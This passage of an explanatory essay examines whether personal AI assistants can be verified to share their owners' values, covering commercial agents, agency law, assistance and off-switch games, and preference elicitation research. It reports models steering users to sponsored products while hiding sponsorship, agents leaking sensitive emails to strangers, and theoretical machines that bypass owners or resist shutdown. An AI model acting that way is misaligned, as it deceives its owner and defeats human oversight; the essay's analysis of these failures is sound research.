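# Verifying that a personal AI assistant shares its owner's values

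## What a personal assistant is and who shapes its behaviour

A personal AI assistant is software that stores information about one person, its owner, and acts for them through their accounts. It reads their mail, keeps their calendar, fills in forms and pays for things. It is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. The model's makers then train it further to hold a conversation and operate other software.

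Someone who gives an AI assistant access to their inbox and credit card has good reason to ask whose values it will follow. Sellers and enthusiasts tend to say it will follow the owner's. That claim is hard to check because "it's on my side" can mean several things, and because the owner is only one of the parties who decide how the assistant behaves.

### The assistants on sale in late 2026

Meta launched its assistant, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Muse can act on a schedule or a trigger, use the owner's logins and build a long-running profile of the owner. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* uses these abilities to distinguish personal agents from ordinary chatbots. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can open a browser, send email, book travel and negotiate on the owner's behalf, and it keeps working after the owner closes the app. It pays with a one-time card number,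 which hides the real card details. It can also phone American businesses and talk to whoever answers.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can reach more than 4,000 apps, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. When idle, a dot looks through the owner's connected apps for useful work, using read-only tools. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article; his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month tier, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026).

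Both companies put checks on the model's actions. A second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse also asks its owner before it sends an email or buys something, but it need not ask before doing tasks that Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* describes as "low-risk". Owners of Dots can write Custom Rules that allow an action, hold it for approval or block it.

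Ana, an invented owner, lets an assistant book her flights. She values an hour of travel time at $40 and wants the assistant to ask her before any purchase above $300. Even these simple wishes raise most of the difficulties in verifying that an assistant shares its owner's values.

### How an assistant is made

A model's developer is the company that trains it. The developer starts with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training software feeds the network passages from websites, books and computer code, and after each one it adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. After training on trillions of these pieces, the model can continue almost any text, including a travel agent's reply or a fraudster's email, but nothing in this stage has trained it to help anyone.

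The next stage trains the model on ratings. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training adjusts the assistant's weights to favour answers that score well. Much of the rating is now automatic. A program checks whether the code ran or the booking went through, or another model grades the answer against written guidelines. The assistant's courteous, helpful character comes largely from this stage. The writer Gwern Branwen (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, complains that it fits the model to a lowest common denominator of human preference, though people differ a great deal in what they prefer. Ana was not one of the raters, and no rater could see why a model gave an answer, so a reply that only looks helpful can score as well as one that helps.

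The provider, the company that runs the assistant, then writes instructions that the model receives before the owner's first message, and decides which tools the model may call and which checks apply. (For Muse and Dots, the provider and developer are the same company; a start-up may build on another firm's model.) The owner adds her own instructions. Memory comes last. In most products, it consists of stored notes about the owner that the software adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. Instinct, a rival to Muse, keeps running notes from its conversations.

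When Ana asks for a flight to Lisbon, the software assembles one long text from the provider's instructions, her rules, the notes about her, her request and whatever the airline's website returned. The model continues that text, and some of what it writes is commands to click and buy. The model's weights are usually the same for Ana as for every other customer.

No line of code contains the assistant's values. The program that runs the model does the same arithmetic whatever the weights are, but different weights can produce very different behaviour. Any values the assistant has are spread across the weights, and no single weight means "prefer the shorter flight". Anyone can read a note in memory such as "an hour is worth $40", but the note is only an input. The weights determine whether the model applies it fully or gives more importance to a provider's sentence about a partner airline.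 The permission rules are readable too, but an inspector could read all of them without learning what the model will do in cases they don't cover.

### Whom it may follow

The standard picture in American agency law is of one principal and one agent who owes that principal undivided loyalty. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that AI agents do not fit this picture. The trainer sets the weights, the host sets policies for serving the model, an application developer wraps it in further software, and the user supplies a prompt. The user cannot see or change most of this. An outsider can bribe or persuade a human agent but cannot rewrite how the agent reasons, whereas the company behind an AI agent created its reasoning. This description holds regardless of what the law should require of providers.

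The parties' wishes often agree, but when they don't, the provider has the first opportunity to bias the result. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The models mostly did this through omission and framing rather than outright lies, which makes it hard for a buyer to notice. For example, Ana might get a good flight and never learn that a better one was available.

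Not all of the provider's influence works against the owner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* reports that before a dot takes an action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information, a review step compares the action with the owner's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. A dot that declines an order may therefore be working as designed, but it is still following someone other than its owner, and anyone who claims that it shares its owner's values has to account for this.

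The sites and strangers the assistant deals with also shape its behaviour. Their words reach the model in the same stream of text as the owner's, and the model has no cryptographic means of telling who its legitimate user is. Cheong and colleagues add that training rewards a model for responding to the instructions it receives. They describe a case, documented by Shapira and colleagues, in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing social security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before complying with a stranger's request, but complied without doing so. Sites can also block an assistant, as Amazon did with Muse on 20 September, citing its terms of service.

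In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz would love an agent's help but does not trust Muse or Dots with his email or banking details. He worries that somebody could exploit the agents and that they could go beyond their owner's instructions.

### Four different claims

According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot picks up what its owner cares about and will "get things done your way". A reader could take that as any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

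- The assistant obeys Ana. It does what her instructions say and stays within the permissions she gave.
- It predicts her. Shown a list of flights, it can pick out the one she would choose.
- It serves her interests. She is better off for having it, whatever drives its choices.
- It shares her values. It ranks outcomes as she would and acts on that ranking, including where she left no instruction and will never look.

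Suppose an airline offers a nine-hour trip for $280 and a six-hour trip for $340. The faster trip costs $60 more but saves three hours, which are worth $120 to Ana, so she gains $60 by taking it. An assistant that only obeys can buy the slow ticket without asking, because $280 is under her threshold. An assistant that has learned only how much she values her time buys the fast ticket without asking, which breaks her rule. Ana would want to hear about the fast flight and decide for herself. Her wish to be asked is as much one of her values as the $40 she puts on an hour, so an assistant that treats that wish as an obstacle doesn't share her values.

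Prediction without the other three can also harm the owner, since a swindler may predict a victim very well. If an assistant's software estimates that Ana will pay up to $120 to save three hours, the assistant could use that figure to find her a bargain, or the airline could use it to decide how far to raise the fare. Good service may last only as long as the provider has an incentive to give it. A provider that depends on Ana's subscription has reason to keep her happy until an airline's commission is worth more than her renewal.

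Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* recounts a real case of obedience without agreement. Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked his Muse to help sell some items on Facebook Marketplace. He reported that it had given someone his home address without permission, for a transaction he had never agreed to. After the story spread and a Meta executive got involved, Robb corrected his account. Muse had drafted a message template that included the pickup address. Robb assumed it would check with him before sending the address to anyone, but he had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so the message went to everyone who made an offer.

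By Robb's own later account, the permission system worked. He had authorised the message, and a log would show no broken rule. Yet a friend helping with the sale would surely have held the address back until there was a buyer, without needing a rule. One incident is little evidence of how often this happens, and a badly worded dialog box may be more to blame than the model. But the incident shows that an assistant can stay within every permission its owner gave and still do something the owner plainly did not want.

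Obedience can also harm the owner directly. A New York venture capitalist used Instinct to look for restaurant tables through Resy, a booking platform. It queried the site "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to a CNN report that Hindustan Times cites, and Resy banned him.

### Two proposals that depend on shared values

Branwen wants to replace the all-purpose chatbot with what he calls a guardian angel, a model trained on one person's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it can write and decide as that person would. It would keep learning, with each new correction updating its weights and not just a file of notes, and it would ask when it was unsure. It could screen its owner's messages for scams and direct other agents on the owner's behalf. Branwen argues that it can be trusted because "by definition" it takes its owner's side and holds the same values.

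A definition can't guarantee that any model someone actually builds will meet it. Branwen does give two reasons to expect success. A model that must predict what a person will say has to learn that person's preferences, and frequent questions let the owner catch mistakes early. On this view, nobody needs to solve the problem of machine values in general, as long as the model's values drift too slowly to matter within one human lifetime. That seems a fair argument that a guardian angel would predict its owner well, but the step from prediction to shared values is doubtful. Branwen himself makes this objection about existing chatbots: "Just because the AI understands, doesn't mean it cares."

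His proposed measurements have the same limit. They include how well the model predicts the owner's text, how often the owner endorses its output and how much the owner edits its drafts. A model that had learned to imitate and please Ana would score well on all of these.

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. He imagines personal agents that bargain with one another over the small harms people do to their neighbours. For example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma could quote a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent would pay it or take another route. Such deals have always been possible in principle, but finding the people affected and negotiating with each of them cost too much. Agents could make this nearly free. The scheme depends on each agent stating its owner's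 wishes accurately. If the parent's agent accepts too low a price because its provider has a contract with the delivery firm, the trucks keep coming and the deal is recorded as voluntary.

Branwen and Krier disagree about who may set limits. Branwen wants no company's constitution or terms of service shaping the owner from inside the guardian angel. Krier places the owner's wishes within the provider's rules, and both within the law, so his agent is only "mostly" aligned to its user. He is also franker about evidence, writing that the hardest part is how to "design and evidence" such an agent and that there "isn't and cannot be any guarantee". He expects competition to make up for this, because customers will quickly spot and leave agents that exploit them. That works for faults customers can see, but much less well for the quiet steering that Cheong and colleagues describe, where Ana cannot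 know which flights the assistant left out.

### Verification, validation and guarantee

Engineers who need evidence of this kind begin with a specification, an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification checks that the system meets the specification, and validation checks that the specification matches what the owner wants. Robb's Muse would have passed verification, since it sent only what his settings allowed, but failed validation.

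Ana's $300 rule shows how easily a written rule can differ from what its owner meant. A programmer can test "no purchase above $300 without approval", but the wording leaves unclear whether the assistant may buy anything cheaper whenever it likes. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises owners to state that a budget is a limit and does not authorise a purchase, because someone who sets aside $100 for a coffee maker may not want one to arrive tomorrow. Testing the assistant against the rule as written would not reveal that Ana meant to allow less.

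A guarantee is a conclusion that must hold if its listed assumptions hold. For example, "The assistant will never spend more than $300 without Ana's approval" could be a guarantee, assuming that every payment passes through the approval check, that the check reads the full price, and that only Ana can approve. Krier denies that guarantees are possible for something much broader, the alignment of an agent with a person. Whether such alignment can be guaranteed depends on what "provably aligned" means.

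## Deciding what "provably aligned" is to mean

A company that calls its assistant "provably aligned" could mean at least six different things, and it could truthfully claim any one of them while the other five were false. For Ana they would amount to this:

| Sense | What someone proves | What the proof is about | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about an idealised design | A machine built to a certain plan does best by letting its owner overrule it | An agent that exists on paper | The owner's choices reflect her values; the machine's starting beliefs allow for the truth; the real product works like the agent on paper |
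| Theorem about a trained model, measured against a reward function | The model's choices score within a stated margin of the best possible | One set of weights and a stated range of inputs | The reward function captures what Ana values; her real requests fall within the range |
| Theorem about which actions can go through | No payment above $300 leaves the account without Ana's approval | The software between the model and her accounts | Every payment passes through that software; it reads the full price; only Ana can approve |
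| Statistical bound from tests | With 95% confidence, the assistant goes against Ana's wishes in fewer than 1 case in 100 | The assistant's behaviour on one kind of task | The test cases resemble her real ones; the grading is right; the assistant behaves the same way outside the test |
| Cryptographic proof of what is running | The server is running a particular model and program | The software on one machine | The hardware is sound and its keys are secret; for the result to matter to Ana, somebody has also examined that model |
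| Evidence that would satisfy an auditor or court | The provider met the required standard | The provider's records, tests and conduct | The standard asks for the right things; the records are complete and honest |

Some of these have little to do with values. A payment check works equally well whether the model behind it favours Ana or a partner airline, and a cryptographic proof could correctly identify a model that cheats her. They are still worth having and much easier to get than a theorem about values. Problems arise when a company has one of them and its customers think it has another.

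Even specialists use "proof" in more than one sense. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that companies developing superhuman AI must prove it is safe and benefits people. He adds that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aeroplane. Proof in this sense is the kind a regulator would accept, whereas Russell's better-known phrase "provably beneficial" refers to a theorem about an idealised design.

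### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell objects to the usual way of building AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks this fails outside the laboratory because people can rarely state their objectives completely. A booking program told only to minimise Ana's travel time would buy a $4,000 ticket to save ten minutes. A capable machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to stop people from interfering, since interference would lower its score.

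Russell proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Most of the argument depends on the machine's uncertainty about what its owner wants. If the machine could never learn more, it might as well average over everything she might want and pursue the average, which would be a fixed objective again. Watching her, asking her and waiting for an answer all become useful once the machine can learn from her behaviour. Russell mentions personal digital assistants as one kind of product that could eventually work this way.

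### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expressed this idea mathematically, in a model that researchers now usually call an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's reward function from what they do.

The game has two players, a human and a machine, who both receive the same reward. The reward is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and machine's actions, and θ stands for what the human values. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the prior, the probability of each possible θ before play starts. At every step, the players see the state, act, observe each other's action and collect the reward. The world then moves to a new state with known probabilities. A discount factor can make later rewards count for less. The best solution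 is the pair of policies, one per player, with the highest expected total reward.

For Ana, θ might be the dollar value of an hour, with a prior spread between $0 and $100. If she pays $60 more for a flight that saves three hours, the machine can rule out every value below $20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's current belief about θ, so the machine can discard the rest of the history.

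Because the human benefits when the machine learns, she has a reason to teach it. In the paper's example, a person makes two office items by hand, and then a machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and each staple 0.51. Working alone, she should make two staples, worth 1.02. But a machine that took this choice at face value would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, a real owner might correct a small mistake she would otherwise let pass, in order to teach the assistant.

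Russell's chapter reports that in this model, under certain assumptions about the prior, a machine that solves the game has non-negative value to the human, and a machine uncertain about her preferences never has a reason to prevent her from switching it off. The 2016 paper ends with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but it does not prove that they would.

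### The off-switch game

The result about switching off comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which reduces the problem to one decision. The machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth some amount U to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

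Suppose Ana's assistant has found a non-refundable fare. From what it has learned about her, booking is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Its options have these expected values:

- Booking without asking: 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off: 0.
- Deferring to Ana, if she never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is worth 4 more than booking because Ana's veto prevents an expected loss of 4. She vetoes only bookings that would hurt her, so a machine whose sole aim is her benefit loses nothing by letting her do so.

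The general theorem requires that the human approve an action exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring is then never worse than the best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. The advantage is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (6 here) and the expected loss from the bad ones (4).

The result holds even when the assistant is very confident. If it were 99% sure that Ana would like the fare, booking would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. The margin would then be only 0.1, down from 4, and at 100% it disappears. The result also requires the veto to depend on what Ana values. A shutdown caused by lightning carries no information about U, so the assistant gains nothing by leaving its off switch exposed to lightning.

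### An owner who makes mistakes

Real owners sometimes misread a date or press the wrong button. Let e be the chance that Ana gives the wrong answer, either by approving a bad fare or by rejecting a good one. Deferring is now worth 0.6 × (1 - e) × 10 - 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 - 10e. If Ana is wrong 20% of the time, deferring yields 4, which is still better than booking without asking. At 40% it yields 2, the same as booking. Above 40%, a machine that maximises her expected benefit books without asking.

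When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the break-even error rate is the probability that the action is bad. An assistant that is 99% confident the action is good stops deferring once its owner errs more than 1% of the time. This is awkward because an owner needs her veto most when her assistant is confident and wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised the problem, pointing out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Their model assumes that people make mistakes less often when more is at stake, rather than at a flat rate, but a confident machine with an unreliable human still stops deferring. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty made it defer more but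 help less.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a few mistakes can be enough to remove an assistant's reason to ask its owner before acting. In an example of Russell's, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel whose value to its owner could be anything from -40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. Neth shifts the range to between -10 and 90, which makes booking worth 40 and asking 40.5. If about 1.2% of the answers the assistant receives are wrong, asking is no longer better. The errors could come from a bad phone line, or from an owner who isn't honest with herself about what she likes.

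Neth also distinguishes deferring to the owner from listening to her. With an error rate of 2%, the assistant would lose nothing by hearing the owner's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

One reply is that overriding a mistaken owner follows from her own values. Neth accepts that this can look reasonable if the assistant's prior is reasonable, but it can look terrible if the prior is strange. The off-switch game appealed to people because nobody would need to write down the right reward function. If deference depends on the prior, somebody has to write down the right prior, which is presumably just as hard.

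The reply also leaves out part of what Ana values. She wants the assistant to ask before any large purchase, even if it would have guessed correctly. A designer could add this to the game by deducting 20 points when the machine books without permission, which would make deferring better than booking unasked at any error rate. But the machine would then defer mostly because of the designer's rule, not because of its own uncertainty.

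The theorem also assumes that asking doesn't burden the human and that the game lasts one round. In the flight example, if the time and irritation of answering took more than 4 points from Ana, the assistant should book without asking. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. ("Corrigible" describes a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off.) They also analyze a 100-round game in which one action is worth -1 and another +1. The machine proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The machine does better by staying on, because it has 99 rounds left in which to find the good action. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", removes this problem, because she can then reject one proposal without ending the game.

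Gleave thinks that nobody would want a perfectly corrigible assistant, and that one that asks only when it is really uncertain would be better, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. That seems right for chores like washing up, but for payments and private messages, many owners would rather put up with some unnecessary questions.

### An assistant that knows more than its owner

Even an owner who never makes a mistake may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, give an example about deleting files. The owner's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that suits only the old system or only the new one, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these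 values:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | -5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the owner has to approve code without knowing which kind it is. Her best plan is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, so their best policy has the assistant sometimes bypass the owner even though she is perfectly rational.

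The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She would then approve only the two matching combinations, the average would rise to 2, and the assistant would have no reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But they also construct cases in which limited communication, or a better-informed owner, makes the best assistant defer less.

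So what the approval screen shows matters for the theorem. If it shows only "Book this flight for $280?", Ana can't know that a six-hour trip was available for $60 more, and her approval is weak evidence of what she values. Matt Robb had the same problem with his Muse when he approved a message without realising who would receive it.

### A machine that starts with the wrong beliefs

The harshest objection is that the people who build the machine may make mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses a game in which the machine has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes its reward function count a large loss as a large gain. The error is harmful given the human's values half the time. In the resulting 5% of cases, the machine takes an action that loses her 50, whatever she tells it, because its faulty reward function ranks that action first under every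 belief it could hold. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than she can ever gain from the game.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, since the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. Hard-coding obedience to the button raises the average to 0.9. But if the faulty machine can take a route on which the button never becomes available, it does, and the loss returns.

Carey argues that hardly anyone will get an entire prior and reward function right, so safety should rest on something smaller, such as one verified module that enforces shutdown. This amounts to preferring a theorem about actions to one about values. It is good advice for an assistant that can spend money, though Carey's example shows that the module must cover every route.

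A machine can go wrong without any programming error. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The robot interprets the person's moves as if she were building alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, she can't stop it from building that shape. Whether she puts her block on top or at the side, the robot puts its block in the other position, which produces the wrong shape.

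Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a robot that treats its owner's move as a deliberate signal can recover from any starting belief in a class of tasks where a single move can reveal the goal. Choosing a flight might sometimes belong to this class, but looking after someone's mail almost certainly doesn't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a machine's uncertainty about what people want only delays the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records his exchange with Russell. A machine that expects to learn more can refuse to shut down, study people until it has nothing useful left to learn, and then act on its conclusions. If those conclusions are wrong, its earlier uncertainty has not protected anyone. For example, a machine mistakenly designed to pursue paperclips in humanity's favourite colour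 would have no further use for people after learning the colour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded part of this. In their model, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. They note that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Ana's assistant also has years of her email to learn from.

Russell answers that the paperclip machine is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. A machine with a broad prior would stay cautious and keep asking. If its prior excluded the exact truth but included something very close, the owner might get 99.9% of the achievable benefit, which is probably far more than she could get alone. Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before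 it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values.

The blog's author doesn't take a side, but thinks they disagree about whether a machine could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected. For a narrow task, Russell's position seems stronger, because it is easy to write a prior that covers every plausible value of Ana's time. But nobody knows how to write a prior that covers everything she cares about, and an assistant that handles her mail, money and friendships will eventually need one.

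In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gets deference without relying on uncertainty. The machine has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing its task. No amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such a machine defers in a one-round game where the owner sees only part of the situation, and extends the guarantees to several rounds. The designers still have to define "truthful" and "low impact" correctly and build a machine that follows the ranking.

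### Whether the theorem applies to real assistants

A language model has no obvious place for a prior over its owner's values. Astral Codex Ten makes this objection about machine learning in general, saying that nobody knows how to write "be uncertain about what Ana wants" into a model's weights. An assistant may well ask, "Shall I book this one?", but the model generates that question the same way it generates any other text, and there is no reason to think it has compared a value of 2 with a value of 6.

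Russell replies that this is true only of systems made entirely by deep learning. AlphaZero, the game-playing program, combines a trained network with a search procedure that people wrote and can read. Similarly, an assistant could use a small program to store the estimate of Ana's hourly value and decide when to ask, while the language model read web pages. The theorem would then apply to the small program, as long as the model reported the fares correctly.

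Computing power is another obstacle, because solving an assistance game exactly requires the machine to plan over every belief it might come to hold. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a rational human, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe the games as largely intractable. The most encouraging result is AssistanceZero, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls the first scalable approach. It gave effective help in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. That suggests assistance games can guide the design of useful software, but a theorem about exact solutions doesn't automatically hold for approximate ones.

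Developers may also be able to train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relays alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly produce a machine that stays correctable. This fits how companies already build assistants. But only tests can show whether the training worked for a given model, so this approach could support at most a statistical bound.

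Neth describes a general dilemma. People can prove interesting things if they make strong assumptions, such as perfect updating of beliefs and perfect access to the owner's preferences, but the machines those proofs describe may never exist. Weak assumptions cover real machines but allow very little to be proved. Most results on assistance games rely on strong assumptions. These results are more useful as advice to designers, for instance to keep the machine's confidence in line with its evidence and to show owners what they are approving, than as evidence about any product.

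### What to ask

Anyone who says that a personal assistant is provably aligned should have answers to these questions:

- What sentence have you proved? "It never spends more than $300 without approval" is something a person could prove. "It shares your values" is not, until somebody defines it.
- Is the proof about the assistant Ana would use or about a simplified agent? If it is about a simplified agent, who has shown that the product behaves like it?
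- Whose reward is in the formula? The basic assistance game has one human in it, but Ana's assistant also follows its provider. The same theorem would hold with the provider in the human's place.
- Which values does the prior rule out, and who chose it?
- How often can the owner be wrong, or the assistant misunderstand her, before the result fails? Has anyone measured how often this happens with real owners?
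- What does the owner see when the assistant asks for approval, and what does it leave out?
- What happens if one of the assumptions turns out to be false? A payment check could be built to refuse everything until somebody repairs it, whereas Carey's faulty machine carries on and ignores the order to stop.

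## Finding out what the owner values

A tester has to know what Ana values before testing whether her assistant shares those values. A tester who works out what Ana wanted only after seeing what the assistant did can justify almost any choice. If the assistant bought a cheap ticket, the tester can say it was saving her money, and if it bought an expensive one, that it was saving her time.

Few owners could write the standard down. Rules like "an hour is worth $40" and "ask me above $300" leave open whether Ana would leave home at 4 a.m. to save $50, or pay extra to travel with her sister. Most questions like these have never come up for her.

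### Where the evidence can come from

Ana's written instructions are the easiest evidence to collect, though they include only what occurs to her to write down. For some values, they are almost the only evidence. An observer could watch her book flights for years without discovering that she wants an assistant to ask her before booking one.

Her past bookings cover things she would never think to mention, and they involved real money. But a receipt doesn't show which other flights she considered, or whether her employer was paying.

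A tester can fill some of the gaps by asking Ana to choose between pairs of options. Suppose the tester assumes only that an hour is worth between $0 and $100 to her, and asks whether she would pay $150 to save three hours. That is $50 an hour, so she says no, and the range shrinks to $0–$50. The next question uses $25 an hour, and she says yes. Each answer halves the range, and after five answers it runs from $37.50 to about $40.60. One mistake can ruin this method. If Ana misreads the first question and says yes, the range becomes $50–$100, and no later question of this kind can bring it back to $40. A careful tester therefore repeats some questions and treats every answer as possibly wrong. People also sometimes say they would pay more than they actually would.

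Long interviews can bring up matters that nobody thought to ask about. Researchers have given language models interviews with real people and had the models answer an opinion survey as those people. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), such models matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, 85% as well as the participants did when they retook it. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% means that the model matched about 68% of their answers. This result is impressive for a poll, but it isn't evidence about how people spend money.

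In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) favours combining what owners say with data about what they do. Owners may deceive the assistant or know themselves poorly, while behavioural data leaves out a lot and needs interpreting.

### Stating preferences or showing them

The economists Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by choosing. Their 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar pairs. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to write good instructions. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would grade the AI against these choices.

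The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 predict each person's new choices from different information:

| What the AI received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Past choices predicted people's answers better than instructions did, but only by three points. With no information about the person, the AI still got 65% right (first row), presumably because most people make similar choices in easy cases. Adding everything a person wrote raised that by only six points. Using past choices, the AI predicted 99% of answers to the easy questions but 69% of answers to the hard ones. Nobody should expect 100%, since people who face the same gamble twice don't always choose the same way. Still, an assistant with this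 record would quite often pick something its owner would not have picked, mainly in the cases where owners differ.

Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions if they came from the harder questions. Two choices from easy questions brought accuracy to only 68%. A questionnaire with a few well-chosen questions may therefore be more useful than one with a long list of obvious ones.

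According to Ellis and Huang, the instructions did worse because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions, using the same 13 choices that the person had been able to look at, the gap nearly vanished, so a better description was possible than the one the person had written. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People wrote about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value".

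The gap was widest for people whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Both chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so the standard theory implies that the person's preference should stay the same. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one reversal of this general kind. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points when the AI used instructions and 2.6 points when it used choices. These people's preferences may be harder to describe, although they have no trouble acting on them.

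The average result also may not hold for a particular owner. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When participants were asked which version should decide for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, excluding ties, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. So Ana's own opinion about how well she has explained herself is weak evidence.

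When a person's instructions and past choices led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If Ana's rules conflict with her habits, which of them her assistant follows may depend on which company trained the model.

### Why choices alone cannot settle it

Even a record of every booking Ana ever made would not be enough for an assistant to calculate what she values. Inferring values from behaviour is the task of inverse reinforcement learning. In one of the field's founding papers, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, even if the behaviour is optimal and the observer knows all of it. An extreme case, which *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes, is the reward function that gives every outcome a score of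 zero. Every policy is then equally good, so whatever Ana does is optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every score leaves the ranking of flights unchanged. Other ambiguity shrinks as the observer sees her choose in more varied situations. If direct flights have always been the cheapest, her bookings fit either a mild or a strong dislike of layovers, and her bookings in a month when direct flights cost more would help show which it is.

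But all this assumes that Ana chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They modeled a person as a reward function R and a planner p, where p is everything that turns wishes into actions, including biases and fatigue. The person's policy is p(R). An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

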